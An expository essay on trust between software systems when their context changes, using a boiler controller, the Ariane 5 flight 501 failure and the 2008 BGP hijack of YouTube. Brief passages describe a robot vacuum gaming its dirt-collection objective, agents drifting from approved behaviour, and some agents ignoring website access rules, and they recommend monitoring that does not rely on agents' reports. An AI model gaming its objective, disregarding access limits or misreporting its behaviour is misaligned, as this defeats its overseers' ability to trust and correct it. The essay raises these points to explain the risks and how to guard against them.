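# Trust Between Software Systems Used Outside the Conditions They Were Designed For

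## What it means for one program to trust another

One program trusts another when it acts on the other's output without checking it independently. For example, a home heating controller fetches the next morning's temperature from a weather service every night, calculates how long the house will take to warm up, and starts the boiler early enough to have the rooms at 19 °C by seven. Nobody reads the forecast before the boiler starts. Similarly, phones set their clocks from time servers, and online shops release goods when a payment company's computer reports that the money has arrived. These arrangements work well while certain conditions hold, but the exchange can continue with no visible change after those conditions have gone.

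### Four parts

The relationship between the controller and the weather service has four parts. The controller is the relying system, which the literature calls the trustor, because it acts on another program's output, request or claim. The weather service is the relied-on system, or trustee. The action is what the controller needs the service to do, which is to supply a temperature for a given hour. The context of use includes the environment, the other parties, and what somebody is using the system for at the time.

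The usual formula for trust in philosophy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* takes from Russell Hardin, has three parts: A trusts B to do X. In *Contextual Trust*, an honours thesis at Stanford, Kearns (2022) argues for adding context as a fourth. His example is an English friend who had just got an American driving licence in a quiet suburb. Kearns lent him the car, and the friend drove the wrong way down a one-way street in San Francisco. Kearns still lends him the car near home but goes along when he drives in the city, so his trust depends on the place even though the people and the action are the same.

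Kearns resists treating "driving in the city" as a different action, which would make three places enough, partly because "drive a car" is already a good description of an action. Software gives a more practical reason to separate an action from its circumstances. The interface between the programs fixes the action, in which one program sends a request and the other returns a number. That exchange can stay the same byte for byte while the house, the owner of the server or the use of the number changes, and an engineer who looks only at the interface will not see the change.

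Kearns builds a context out of facts about the truster and the truster's beliefs, including beliefs about how the trustee has done in other contexts. This excludes any fact about the trustee that the truster doesn't know, which makes sense if the aim is to explain why a person trusts. For programs, it would exclude the facts that cause failures, since a heating controller, for example, may have no variable for altitude. When the account is applied to machines, the context of use therefore has to include whatever affects the outcome, whether or not either program holds data about it.

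### Nobody in between

The exchange has no human overseer in the narrow sense that nobody looks at the forecast before the boiler acts on it. People wrote both programs, somebody pays for them, and the householder can read the log the next day or cut the power. A person checking the forecast might question a prediction of 3 °C if there was ice on the inside of the window, but the controller responds only to conditions for which a programmer wrote a test.

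It is often impractical for the relying system to check everything itself. To verify a forecast in full, the controller would need its own weather model, and then it would have no use for the service. Kearns likewise observes that people have too little time to verify most of what they act on. Kearns also points to "zero trust" network security, which gives devices minimal permissions until they pass strong authentication, under the motto "never trust, always verify", but authentication only establishes who sent a message and doesn't show that the message is right.

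### Trust, trustworthiness and mere reliance

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes trust as an attitude of the party that relies on another, and trustworthiness as a property of the party relied on. For programs, behaviour can stand in for the attitude. A controller trusts a forecasting service if it acts on the forecast without an independent check. The service is trustworthy if it actually behaves as the controller needs in the conditions at hand.

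The two can easily differ. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith et al., 2025) reviews how several disciplines handle the difference and takes two terms from Lee and See's work on automation. Calibration is how closely trust matches real capability, and resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. A boiler controller that treats every forecast as accurate has no resolution, because it would start the boiler by the same rule even if the forecasts became twice as inaccurate.

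Baltes and colleagues distinguish justified trust, which rests on good evidence, from well-grounded trust, which matches what the trustee is really like. In their example, forged performance reports lead to trust that is justified but not well-grounded. A change of context can have the same result even when the evidence is genuine and carefully gathered, because that evidence comes from conditions that no longer hold.

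Engineers can call a resource "trusted" without implying that it deserves trust. *Trust in ICT 2017* (2017), from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, defines a trusted resource as one that you have no choice but to trust and whose failure would compromise the system.

Many philosophers would object that none of this is trust. Annette Baier's test, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is whether the truster can be betrayed. Someone whose alarm clock breaks may be disappointed, but the clock has not betrayed them, so they merely relied on it. Kearns argues that a person can trust a machine such as a phone or a self-driving car. He borrows from C. Thi Nguyen the idea that trust is an unquestioning attitude, like a climber's towards a rope, and adds that the truster must be counting on the outcome for some end of their own. But he allows only human beings as trusters,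 which rules out a controller trusting a weather service. Mariarosaria Taddeo, who modelled trust between artificial agents, called it "e-trust" to mark the difference, and Ess, in a chapter of a handbook on the philosophy of trust, notes that she recognises it as a limited sense of the word.

Philosophers who distinguish trust from reliance mostly appeal to the trustee's motives and the truster's right to feel wronged. A heating controller cannot be let down, so it cannot trust in this sense. But this matters little when deciding whether one program may safely act on another's output. The controller still depends on something that may fail, and if it doesn't check the output it receives, the house can go cold. Some philosophers define even trust between people as only a judgement that the risk of relying on someone is low. Critics object that this definition loses the distinction between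 trust and reliance, but that distinction does not apply between programs. Trust between programs should therefore be understood in this thinner sense, which doesn't require feelings or goodwill.

### A proof that outlives its assumption

Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets a specification, provides the most exact way to state what a relying system may count on. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, a 2015 document to which staff of the Future of Life Institute contributed, gives the general form of such a result: if the environment satisfies assumption φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirement ψ.

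The heating controller can have a small theorem of this kind. Suppose the house sits at 15 °C overnight and, with the boiler on, warms by 2 + 0.1T degrees an hour, where T is the outdoor temperature in °C. It has to gain 4 degrees by seven. The controller takes the forecast F, subtracts 3 degrees for safety, and starts the boiler

4 / (2 + 0.1(F − 3)) hours before seven.

Let φ be the assumption that the real temperature is never more than 3 degrees below the forecast, so T ≥ F − 3, and let ψ be the requirement that the house is at 19 °C or more at seven. For forecasts above −17 °C, where the formula makes sense, φ implies ψ. If φ holds, the house warms at least at the rate given by the formula, so it gains the 4 degrees it needs by seven. With a forecast of 3 °C, for example, that rate is 2 degrees an hour, so the boiler starts at five.

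The owner then installs the same controller in an identically built cabin 2,000 metres up the mountain, still connected to the town's forecast. The forecast is again 3 °C, but outside the cabin it is −10 °C. The boiler starts at five, the rooms warm by 1 degree an hour, and at seven they are at 17 °C. The proof is still correct, but it assumes φ, which is false at the cabin. The controller's code doesn't test φ, so no alarm sounds.

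*A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* describes two ways a verified system can still go wrong. The assumption φ can be false, or the system can meet the requirement ψ and people dislike the result. For the second, the survey borrows an example from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, in which a robot vacuum cleaner whose task is to pick up as much dirt as possible empties its container on the floor and cleans up the same dirt again. The two problems can also combine, so that meeting ψ does harm only because φ is false. For example, a rule that the boiler must never run for more than three hours a night saves fuel in the town but could freeze the pipes at the cabin.

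According to the survey, proof is harder for AI systems because designers only partly know a robot's surroundings, whereas conventional software runs on a fixed and known machine model. Designers may still be able to prove that the system acts correctly given the knowledge it has. But the controller at the cabin did act correctly given the data it had, so this kind of proof shifts the burden to whoever supplies the data.

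Much of φ never gets written down. A design assumption is any condition that must hold for a system's guarantee to hold, whether or not anyone recorded it. The survey's list of the most hazardous kinds of bug includes those that lie dormant in ordinary testing and appear in larger settings, such as integer overflow (a number too big for the space the program reserves for it), and those that come from differences in libraries, environment or hardware. Each kind arises when a condition that was true where the program ran before no longer holds.

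### How a context changes

The move to the cabin changed the physical environment, but the other parties can change too. If the weather company closes and lets its internet address lapse, a stranger could register the address and start answering requests, and the controller would keep fetching numbers from it. Or the company might simply update its software and start sending temperatures in Fahrenheit.

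The purpose can change while everything else stays the same. The owner connects the frost heater in a greenhouse to the same forecast. An error of 3 degrees was within the margin for the house, but in the greenhouse it can kill the seedlings. The forecast is as accurate as before, but its new use requires more accuracy.

Some of these changes are easier to detect than others. A new physical environment usually shows up in measurements, and a thermometer on the cabin wall would have exposed the problem. A new party may be hostile and deliberately imitate the old one, sending plausible numbers except on the night when accuracy matters most. A new purpose may leave no trace in the data, because the data are still correct, so only someone who knows what the output is for can find the fault.

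Designers cannot always set clear limits on a system's environment. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), the report of three workshops on how to justify confidence in autonomous systems, describes operating environments with no clear boundaries. These environments evolve, sometimes change abruptly, and may contain adversaries.

### Grounds for reliance

The 2015 survey argues that as AI systems grow more complex and people network them together, "they will have to intelligently manage their trust". It devotes one sentence to this and names two lines of research, statistical models of behaviour and reputation, both of which rely on past conduct. A system can have at least four kinds of grounds for acting on another's output: verified identity, declared limits, a track record, and enforced restrictions on what can happen.

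Verified identity is evidence, usually cryptographic, of who is at the other end. Its value depends on what the evidence shows. An ordinary web certificate shows control of an internet address, which the stranger who registered the lapsed address has, so the controller would need a check tied to the weather company's own key. Even a perfect identity check would not have helped the cabin, where the right company sent an honest forecast for the wrong place.

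Declared limits state the conditions under which an output is good. For example, a forecast might come with a statement that it holds for the town, below 500 metres, to within 3 degrees. Developers of automated vehicles and aircraft record such conditions as an operational design domain. Some machines exchange them as guarantees about a component's own output and demands that other components must meet for those guarantees to hold. Of the four grounds, only declared limits state φ openly. They work if someone has written them, they are correct, and the relying system compares them with its own situation. The philosopher John Hardwig, whose work on testimony Kearns discusses, similarly requires that human experts not be misled about the limits of their own knowledge.

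A program can use another program's track record to predict its behaviour. *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence* (2014) defines one agent's trust in another as its prediction that the other will provide a good service in future, which the agent updates as evidence comes in. Taddeo's e-trust uses a simpler measure, the share of the trustee's past actions towards the same or similar goals that succeeded. This score can be slow to reflect a change in conditions. If 980 of the first 1,000 forecasts were good enough, the score is 0.98. If the next twenty forecasts all fail after the move to the cabin, the score is still 980/1,020, or 0.96. Giving recent evidence more weight makes the score respond faster, but also makes it vary more by chance.

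Models that compute trust from evidence depend on assumptions of their own. *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence* assumes that each agent behaves according to a fixed type, which rewards and sanctions don't change and which is the same towards everyone it deals with. Yet it also gives possible changes in behaviour as one reason to update trust. Updating helps when the change is slow or visible, but not when a party behaves well for a thousand small transactions in order to cheat on a large one. Any trust score, a number computed from evidence that indicates how far to rely on a system, has the same limitation.

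Enforced restrictions limit the damage a program can do by limiting its authority, the actions it is permitted to take, without having to predict its behaviour. If a separate thermostat cuts the boiler off at 23 °C, a false forecast cannot overheat the house. Restrictions are therefore more reliable than the other grounds for trust when the context changes, but they can still fail because someone chose the limit with a particular setting in mind, as with the three-hour limit on the boiler. They also depend on someone to enforce them. *Trust Without Trusting* (2026) describes SAGA, a system that enforces policy on AI agents through a central provider, as strong within one administrative domain. Between organisations, SAGA requires a party that all of them already trust.

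Trust can also be divided into kinds other than these four. *Trust Without Trusting* cites a taxonomy by Hu and Rong with six kinds of trust between agents: Brief, Claim, Proof, Stake, Reputation and Constraint. Reputation and Constraint closely match track record and enforced restrictions. Stake, something of value that a party stands to lose, has no counterpart among the four. It affects the incentives of whoever runs the other program, so it offers little protection when the operator is honest but the program's forecasts are for the wrong altitude.

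### Checking that continues

If a guarantee depends on φ and φ can lapse, approving a system before use does not ensure that the guarantee will continue to hold. Topcu and colleagues concluded that assurance is context-dependent and "not once and for all". An assurance argument, the reasoned case that a system is fit for use, is useful only in its intended context, and whoever writes one should state what it does and does not guarantee and how sensitive it is to shifts. For systems that learn while they run, the report recommends that developers "provisionally verify, continually re-validate the assumptions", and keep revising the design. These recommendations reflect the judgment of workshop participants rather than experiments, but the logic of φ and ψ supports the same conclusion.

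In *From Trust-by-Design to Continuous Trust in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Fettke and Reisig (2026) describe an older approach, trust by design, in which someone proves the software correct and outsiders have to trust the proof. This approach fails when people and machines take part in the process, because a clerk can break a rule even if the software is flawless. They propose continuous trust, in which outsiders compare the process as it runs with a formal model of how it should run. Outsiders cannot always wait until the process ends to do this, because some violations are undetectable afterwards.

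The worked example is a shop's refund department. Eve and Bob may decide claims about hats, and Bob and Leo may decide claims about shirts. Nobody may decide their own claim, a claim may pass to another staff member at most once, and every claim must end in approval or rejection. The department logs each step, and an observer joins the steps into a process. If the log shows Eve taking on a hat claim and Leo then replacing her, no process in the model matches, so the observer has found a violation.

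The method depends on the log. Fettke and Reisig sort processes by whether they occurred, whether anyone observed them and whether the model contains them. One resulting group is processes that occurred but were neither observed nor modeled. Comparing the observations with the model cannot catch these, and the paper's refund example assumes that every irregular process was observed. The comparison would also miss a change of purpose, since the department could follow every rule in a model that no longer suits the goods it sells. "Trust" is also an odd name for the practice, because the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that, beyond some point, the more one monitors people, the less one trusts them. The observer produces evidence on whether reliance is still justified.

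When both parties are programs, the observer can be a third program called a runtime monitor, which watches a running system and signals when an assumption or limit is broken. At the cabin, the monitor would need an outdoor thermometer and would only have to compare T with F − 3. It would also need to give its warning early enough. At −10 °C the rooms take four hours to warm by 4 degrees, so a warning at five o'clock, when the boiler was due to start, would come two hours late.

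With many programs, checking each pair is not enough. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, present the views of more than 100 contributors on topics including AI agents, which are language models connected to tools to carry out tasks in several steps. They warn that an agent in operation may no longer behave as it did when somebody approved it, and say that monitoring for such drift should run independently of the agent and not rely on its reports. They also advise those who deploy agents to test them together, even when each has passed a safety evaluation, because failures can arise from the interaction alone. Heating controllers could fail this way too. If ten thousand houses with electric boilers use the same forecast, all the boilers start at five and may overload the local grid, even though every controller does what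 its designer proved it would do.

Some ways of managing trust between agents are more developed than others. Casper and Mindermann find the most agreement on identity. Agent-specific credentials are spreading, although some popular agents still ignore the files that state what automated visitors may do on a website. The report describes reputation and contracting mechanisms for agents as things for researchers to design. Tools for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour are less mature, and runtime monitoring mostly happens inside individual systems, so it covers only one side of an exchange.

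## Ariane 5, 1996: navigation software reused on a different rocket

The first Ariane 5, a European launch rocket, lifted off from Kourou in French Guiana on 4 June 1996. It carried the four Cluster satellites, which were to study how the Sun and the Earth interact, according to *Flight 501 failure* (1996), a statement the European Space Agency (ESA) issued two days later. The rocket flew normally for about half a minute, then swerved, broke up and exploded. ESA and the French space agency, CNES, appointed the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions. The board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to a navigation unit that had worked on the older Ariane 4 rocket and that engineers had reused almost unchanged.

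### What the on-board computer relied on

The on-board computer ran the flight program and steered the rocket by swivelling the nozzles of the two boosters and the main engine. It could not measure the rocket's direction itself, so it relied on the inertial reference system. This unit used laser gyros, accelerometers and its own computer to calculate the rocket's velocity and its attitude (the direction it was pointing).

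The rocket carried two of these units, with identical hardware and software. One was active and the other ran alongside it as a spare. If the on-board computer detected that the active unit had failed, it switched to the spare, if the spare was working. Otherwise it steered by whatever the active unit sent. The interface between the units and the on-board computer was much as it would have been on Ariane 4, but the rocket was different.

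### Thirty seconds of flight

The failure began in a function that Ariane 5 did not need in flight. Before launch, each unit must align itself by finding the vertical from gravity and north from the Earth's rotation. The calculation assumes that the rocket is standing still at a known place. After lift-off, it treats the rocket's movements as sensor errors, so its results are meaningless.

Engineers had nevertheless kept alignment running into the flight, for a reason that applied to earlier Ariane models. On Ariane 4, the units entered flight mode nine seconds before the end of the countdown, and events that took hours to reset began at five seconds. If controllers halted the countdown between those two points, a unit that had stopped aligning would need 45 minutes or more to realign, and a short launch window might close. Alignment therefore continued for 50 seconds after flight mode began,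 which gave the ground equipment time to take back control. Launch crews used this feature once, in 1989.

Ariane 5 had a different preparation sequence, but its developers kept the feature so that the two rockets would have the same software. The Inquiry Board presumed that the developers did not want to change a program that worked. On Ariane 5, flight mode began three seconds before main-engine ignition, so alignment was due to stop 47 seconds after ignition, about 40 seconds into the flight.

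The alignment function calculates an internal value called the horizontal bias, or BH, which indicates alignment precision and depends on the horizontal velocity the unit senses. Ariane 5 accelerates hard at the start, and its horizontal velocity builds up five times as fast as Ariane 4's, so BH rose much higher than it ever had before.

The software stored BH as a 64-bit floating-point number, which can hold very large values, and then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold only whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. Suppose that BH is proportional to horizontal velocity and reaches 8,000 (an invented figure) at some moment in an Ariane 4 flight. The upper limit is then about four times that value. If horizontal velocity builds up five times as fast, BH reaches 40,000 at the same moment, which is too large for the 16-bit integer.

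At 36.7 seconds after ignition, the conversion failed in the spare unit, and the processor raised an exception, a signal that an operation cannot be completed. For any exception, the specification required the unit to report the failure on the data bus (the shared line between the computers), store the circumstances in memory and shut down its processor. The active unit failed for the same reason about 0.05 seconds after the spare.

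The on-board computer now had no working unit to switch to. The active unit had put a diagnostic bit pattern on the bus, and the on-board computer treated it as flight data. It wrongly calculated that the rocket was pointing far off course and swung the nozzles to their extreme position to correct the error. At 39 seconds, eight seconds before the alignment function was due to switch itself off, the rocket was flying at more than 20 degrees to the oncoming air. The boosters tore away from the main stage, which triggered the self-destruct system.

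### Why nobody saw the limit

The programmers knew that conversions like this one could fail, but protecting a conversion takes processor time, and they had accepted a maximum workload target of 80% for the unit's computer. They therefore analysed every operation that might raise an exception, found seven variables at risk and protected four. They left the other three, including BH, unprotected because they reasoned that physical limits or a large safety margin would keep the values in range.

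The conclusion about BH was true on Ariane 4, because that rocket's trajectory in the first 40 seconds keeps the value well below the limit. In *Ariane 5*, a column for software engineers, Nuseibeh (1997) called the decision correct when the engineers made it and wrong once the requirements had changed. He blamed risk management, because nobody reviewed the decision as the project developed. But the Inquiry Board found that when the engineers made the decision, they had not fully understood what values BH might take if alignment ran after lift-off. The unit's record on Ariane 4 was good partly because that rocket's flights never tested the engineers' reasoning with values of BH near the limit.

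Later reviewers had little chance of finding the assumption. The Inquiry Board found no justification in the source code for the missing protection, and the volume of project documents unintentionally made the decision hard for outsiders to find. The project partners, at several contractual levels, had agreed on which variables to protect. They had also agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's requirements and specification.

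The supplier therefore tested the unit against a document that did not describe the new flight. Its environmental tests were rigorous and went beyond what was expected for Ariane 5, but none simulated the Ariane 5 countdown and trajectory. This could have been tested on the ground, using simulated accelerometer signals and a turntable to imitate the rocket's rotation. The Inquiry Board judged that such a test would have exposed the fault.

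Engineers had another opportunity to find the fault at the project's simulation facility, where they ran complete missions in a closed loop: the on-board computer's commands changed the simulated motion, which changed the data sent back to the computer. The planners first intended to connect the real navigation units and feed them simulated sensor signals, but in 1992 they decided to use software models of the units instead. The test electronics could not supply signals as precise as the navigation software needed, and the facility worked in steps of 6 milliseconds, while the unit worked in steps of 1. Only a model could simulate equipment failures. The planners also considered the units fully qualified by their own tests.

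The Inquiry Board accepted these arguments as technically valid but thought the decision wrong, because a system test has to verify the whole system for its particular application, even if the test is somewhat less accurate as a result. The argument from earlier qualification was the weakest, because the equipment tests that supposedly made it unnecessary to include the real units in the system tests had not covered the rocket's trajectory, which was missing from the specification. After the accident, investigators reproduced the failure in a simulation by running the unit's software with the trajectory the rocket had actually flown.

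### Two units with one error

A spare unit protects against random hardware faults, such as a component that wears out. If such a fault stops a unit on one flight in 1,000, and the faults are independent, both units fail on only one flight in a million. But when both units run the same program and sense the same motion, they will overflow together, so the pair is no safer against this kind of error than a single unit, and adding more copies would not help. NASA (2022) teaches engineers in training slides that a software failure normally affects all the redundant computers in the same way and at the same time.

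In *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, Le Lann (1996) concluded that engineers may use identical copies only if they have proved that the shared design is free of such faults. Otherwise, the copies must differ. But different designs offer only partial protection, because two teams working separately from a specification that omitted the Ariane 5 trajectory could both have decided that 16 bits were enough.

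The shutdown rule came from the same concern with hardware. If an exception means that a component has broken, it makes sense to stop the unit and let the spare take over. On flight 501, two healthy units shut down under this rule because of a calculation the flight did not need. Restarting them was not feasible because attitude is too difficult to recalculate after a shutdown. The Inquiry Board attributed the rule to a view in the Ariane programme that software is correct until shown to be at fault. It recommended assuming instead that software is faulty until the best accepted methods can demonstrate that it is correct.

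Switching to a spare also works best when a failed computer stops producing output. Le Lann found that the designers had implicitly assumed this "crash-only" behaviour, although the unit put diagnostic data on the bus when it failed. Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* examined 55 aerospace incidents from 1962 to 2023 and found that in 85% of them the software produced wrong output rather than none. The proportion among all software errors may be lower, since an error that stops one computer while another carries on is less likely to become a historic incident. A NASA bulletin (2023) on the same incidents attributes 40% of the errors to missing code, a description that fits the lack of protection on BH.

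A better check in the on-board computer would have kept the diagnostic pattern away from the nozzles. Le Lann proposed separate tasks for flight data and error messages, but he conceded that this would not have saved flight 501. Once both units had stopped, the on-board computer had no source of attitude data.

### A declaration of limits

The unit's specification did not list the restrictions on its use that came from its implementation. The Inquiry Board wrote that such a declaration "should be mandatory for every mission-critical device", and that it would have revealed the conflict with the Ariane 5 trajectory. For this unit, one line might have been enough: BH must stay between −32,768 and 32,767 while alignment runs. This restriction came from the choice of a 16-bit integer and not from a customer's request, so an engineer who read only the requirements would not have found it. Writing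 it down would have made explicit part of φ, the assumption on which the unit's guarantee depended.

An engineer would still have had to compare the declaration with the planned flight, which meant calculating from the trajectory's positions and velocities how large BH would become. The Inquiry Board recommended that the project make all restrictions on the use of equipment explicit, identify the implicit assumptions in its code, and include trajectory data in specifications and test requirements. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996), the agency's response to the findings, promised that equipment makers would report how their equipment behaves, both normally and when it fails, and that the rocket's designers would tell the makers how they intended to use it in flight.

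### The dispute over preconditions

Engineers soon disagreed about where such a limit belongs and whether writing it down would have been enough. Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, argued that the real error was to reuse software without a precise specification. In the method they advocate, programmers write the conditions for using a routine into the code. A precondition states what the caller must supply, and a postcondition states what the routine will deliver. For the conversion, they proposed the precondition `horizontal_bias <= Maximum_bias`. They concluded that a language with built-in support for such conditions would probably have prevented the crash.

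They considered the precondition most useful as documentation. A competent quality team, they argued, would have checked every call against every precondition and immediately seen that Ariane 5 violated this one. A compiler option could also have turned the precondition into an automatic check during testing, but they doubted that the project would have left the check on in flight, given the limits on performance. Even if it had, the outcome would probably have been the same, because a violated precondition raises an exception and the unit was specified to shut down on any exception. On flight 501, the processor detected the overflow without a precondition, but this did not help because nobody had prepared a useful response.

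Ken Garlington had worked on flight-control software for aircraft including the F-16 and F-22. His detailed reply, *Critique of "Put it in the contract"* (Garlington, 1997), set out what would have had to go right for the documentation to work. A programmer who considered the overflow impossible would have had to write the precondition anyway, and write it correctly. The right experts would have had to read the code rather than the project documents, and pick this condition out from many others. They would also have needed the Ariane 5 flight profile, which the partners had deliberately left out of the unit's specification.

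The last of these conditions most weakens Jézéquel and Meyer's claim. A reviewer who has a value for `Maximum_bias` but no trajectory cannot tell whether Ariane 5 will exceed that value. Testing has the same problem because the supplier had only Ariane 4 flight data. With that data, BH stays below the limit, so the precondition holds and the test passes.

Garlington also found mistakes in the precondition. In the version he read, the routine took an integer as its input, so the overflow would have happened before the check. The version in the magazine *Computer* takes a floating-point number, which avoids this problem. He also objected that the condition sets no lower bound, which is true of both versions, so a value of −40,000 would satisfy it and still not fit into 16 bits. Two specialists who already knew about the accident left out half of the range, so a programmer who thought the overflow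 impossible could easily have done the same.

The argument about checking every call has a further weakness. Jézéquel and Meyer describe Ariane 5 software calling Ariane 4 routines, as if a new program had used an old part incorrectly. But the project had reused the whole unit, including the code that calculated BH and the code that converted it. Garlington made a related point in an April 1997 online post, writing that methods that assume the reuse of software modules work poorly when people reuse an entire system of hardware and software. The program conflicted with the motion of the rocket, so a reviewer could have checked every part of the software against the rest and found nothing wrong.

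Garlington concluded that preconditions were not necessary either, because an integrated test with the real unit and the Ariane 5 trajectory would have exposed the fault in the code as it stood. The Inquiry Board's simulations after the accident support this conclusion. However, the fault was easy to catch this way because it appeared on a normal flight with no other failure and stopped both units. A test of the normal flight will miss a limit that is exceeded only in rare conditions, and a written record of the allowed range is much more useful in that case.

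Robert Dewar, an advocate of Ada, the language of the unit's software, agreed that complete interface requirements are a good idea but found the case for Meyer's own language, Eiffel, "entirely unconvincing". On the web page that carries Dewar's comments, Jézéquel answered Garlington with a more modest claim than the original article's. He wrote that contracts are neither sufficient nor strictly necessary to prevent such a failure, but that it is necessary to check a component's specification before reusing it in a new context. Garlington's objections do not refute this narrower claim. It establishes that the limit must accompany the component, in whatever notation, but not who should compare the limit with the new use.

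Le Lann assigned that work to system engineers, who divide a whole system into parts and specify each one. The size of BH depends on a physical quantity, the rocket's horizontal velocity, so a programmer cannot be expected to guess it. He argued that if the project had built the same conversion into a chip, with the same 16 bits for the result, the rocket would have been lost in the same way and the inquiry would have called it a hardware error. He attributed the fault to an incomplete account of what Ariane 5 required and to the size of BH that followed from it.

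The thought experiment shows that better programming to the same specification would not have saved the flight, but it does not show that his preferred remedy would have. In that approach, engineers prove the design and the sizes of its variables correct before anyone builds the parts, and they must ask the customer for the range of every external quantity. The partners would have had to give a figure for BH. But the same partners had agreed to omit the trajectory, and they could have given the range from Ariane 4, which would have made the proof valid for Ariane 4 rather than Ariane 5.

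### The repairs

The ESA Bulletin reported the changes to the navigation unit in February 1997. Engineers had stopped the alignment function from running in flight and changed the software so that exceptions would no longer shut down the processor. If the processor still shut down, the unit would hold its last valid values. The project team also committed to recording the flight limits of all its on-board software and cataloguing everything that might pass over the data bus. They added interfaces for the unit's real processor to the simulation facility.

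The Inquiry Board wanted sensors to keep sending their best estimates after an error, but Garlington warned that this could hide the random hardware faults that the original shutdown rule was meant to catch. A unit with a broken component might then keep sending plausible but wrong numbers while a working backup went unused.

The second Ariane 5 flew on 30 October 1997, 16 months after the first, as FlightGlobal's *Success of Ariane 5 buoys Europe despite low orbit* reported. The main stage shut down slightly early, but according to ESA's *Ariane-502* (1998), the flight data showed that the rocket had performed well overall. Le Lann had written before the flight that successful flights would not prove the on-board system correct, because it might still rely on similar assumptions about other variables.

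## Internet routing: a protocol for cooperating networks, now used by strangers

The internet joins many thousands of separate networks belonging to telephone companies, universities, firms and governments. Engineers call each network an autonomous system (AS) and identify it by a number. Routers at the networks' borders use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to exchange messages listing the addresses they can reach. A router that receives such a message can start sending traffic along the new route almost at once, without a person reading the message first.

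### How an announcement spreads

An announcement contains a block of addresses and the list of networks that lead to it. Suppose AS10 holds a block. It announces the block to AS20 with the path "10", AS20 passes this on to AS30 as "20 10", and AS30 passes it to AS40 as "30 20 10". Traffic for the block then flows the other way, from AS40 to AS10. If AS40 also receives the path "50 10", it will usually choose that one because it is shorter, unless its operator has set other preferences. The last number in a path is the origin, the network where the addresses are supposed to be.

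AS40 has no connection to AS10. It relies on AS30, which relies on AS20. CircleID's *Pakistan Hijacks YouTube* calls this a "transitive trust model".

*A Border Gateway Protocol (BGP)* (Lougheed and Rekhter, 1989), the first specification, lists the checks a router makes on each message. The router rejects a message if a field is malformed, if a network number is invalid, or if the same autonomous system appears twice in the path, because traffic might then loop. If the message passes these checks and the route is better than the current one, the router sends the route to its neighbours. None of the checks tests whether the originating network holds the addresses. The specification also lets neighbouring routers authenticate each other, but this is off by default.

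Authentication would not have closed the gap, because a shared password on the connection between two routers keeps outsiders from inserting messages but does not stop a legitimate neighbour from sending false information (Murphy, 2006, *BGP Security Vulnerabilities Analysis*). The protocol delivers traffic to the right place only if each network announces only addresses that it holds or can reach. This condition is φ for internet routing, and the 1989 specification does not state it.

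### The operators of 1989

The specification does not describe who would run the routers either, but it gives some idea of the setting. BGP then ran on Cisco routers and on the switching systems of NSFNET, a research network funded by the US National Science Foundation. Its designers drew on experience with an earlier protocol on NSFNET. Little (1989), in *Goals and Functional Requirements for Inter-Autonomous System Routing*, counted just over 330 operational networks in January 1988 and asked for a design that could handle 10,000 autonomous systems.

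Little partly foresaw an internet of strangers in 1989, predicting many separate owners whose willingness to cooperate would vary widely, and asking for credible routing data. An appendix to Little's document suggested accepting a link between two networks only if both ends reported it, so that a single router could not invent one. But the document left out security issues, and it appeared four months after the BGP specification. *Analysis of Inter-Domain Routing Requirements and History* (Davies and Doria, 2010) reproduces a later comment by Yakov Rekhter, one of BGP's designers, calling Little's document "totally irrelevant" to the protocol's development.

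Davies and Doria write that the internet has since moved from single to multiple administrative control, and that routing between networks now happens in a "climate of distrust" among commercial competitors. Murphy likewise dates the protocol to before the internet became "contentious". Routers were now dealing with different parties, but they still received the same kind of message and applied much the same checks.

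### Pakistan Telecom and YouTube, February 2008

An IPv4 address, the older type of internet address, has 32 bits. Engineers write a block of addresses with a slash and the number of leading bits its addresses share, so a /22 leaves 10 bits free and contains 1,024 addresses. A /24 contains 256 and a /25 128. The more bits the addresses share, the smaller and more specific the block.

In February 2008 YouTube (AS36561) was announcing the address block 208.65.152.0/22, which runs from 208.65.152.0 to 208.65.155.255. The website's three addresses were all in one quarter of that block, 208.65.153.0/24.

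Pakistan's government ordered the country's internet providers to block YouTube. Brown, Underwood and Zmijewski (2008), in *YouTube Hijacked*, thought Pakistan Telecom (AS17557) did this with an internal route that discarded traffic for the /24. *A Pakistani ISP "Hijacks" Youtube* (2008) instead describes machines set up with YouTube's addresses. Either way, the false route did what Pakistan Telecom wanted as long as it stayed inside Pakistan.

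*YouTube Hijacking*, a case study by RIPE NCC, the registry that allocates internet addresses in Europe and the Middle East, reconstructs what happened on 24 February. At 18:47 UTC Pakistan Telecom began announcing 208.65.153.0/24 to the outside world. Its provider, PCCW Global (AS3491), passed the announcement on without checking it.

When two blocks both contain a destination, a router follows the more specific one, however long its path. This rule lets a company announce one large block and still direct part of it elsewhere. Under this rule, a router with both routes sent YouTube's traffic to Pakistan, even though YouTube's own /22 was still in place. Within two minutes, the false route had reached its widest spread among the networks RIPE NCC monitors.

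YouTube responded at 20:07 by announcing the same /24. The two routes were equally specific, so routers chose between them by other rules, such as path length, and Pakistan Telecom still received part of the traffic. David Ulevitch reported in a post to a network operators' mailing list, *RIPE NCC publishes case study of hijack* (2008), that none of YouTube's paid carriers seemed to have accepted the new announcement, and he blamed strict filters on what customers may announce. Such filters apparently blocked YouTube's correction, although at PCCW they could have stopped Pakistan Telecom's announcement.

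At 20:18 YouTube announced the two /25 halves of the block. Routers that received them would use them instead of the /24, but few received them. When RIPE NCC looked up one of YouTube's addresses afterwards, 105 of the monitored networks had the /24 and only 21 had the /25.

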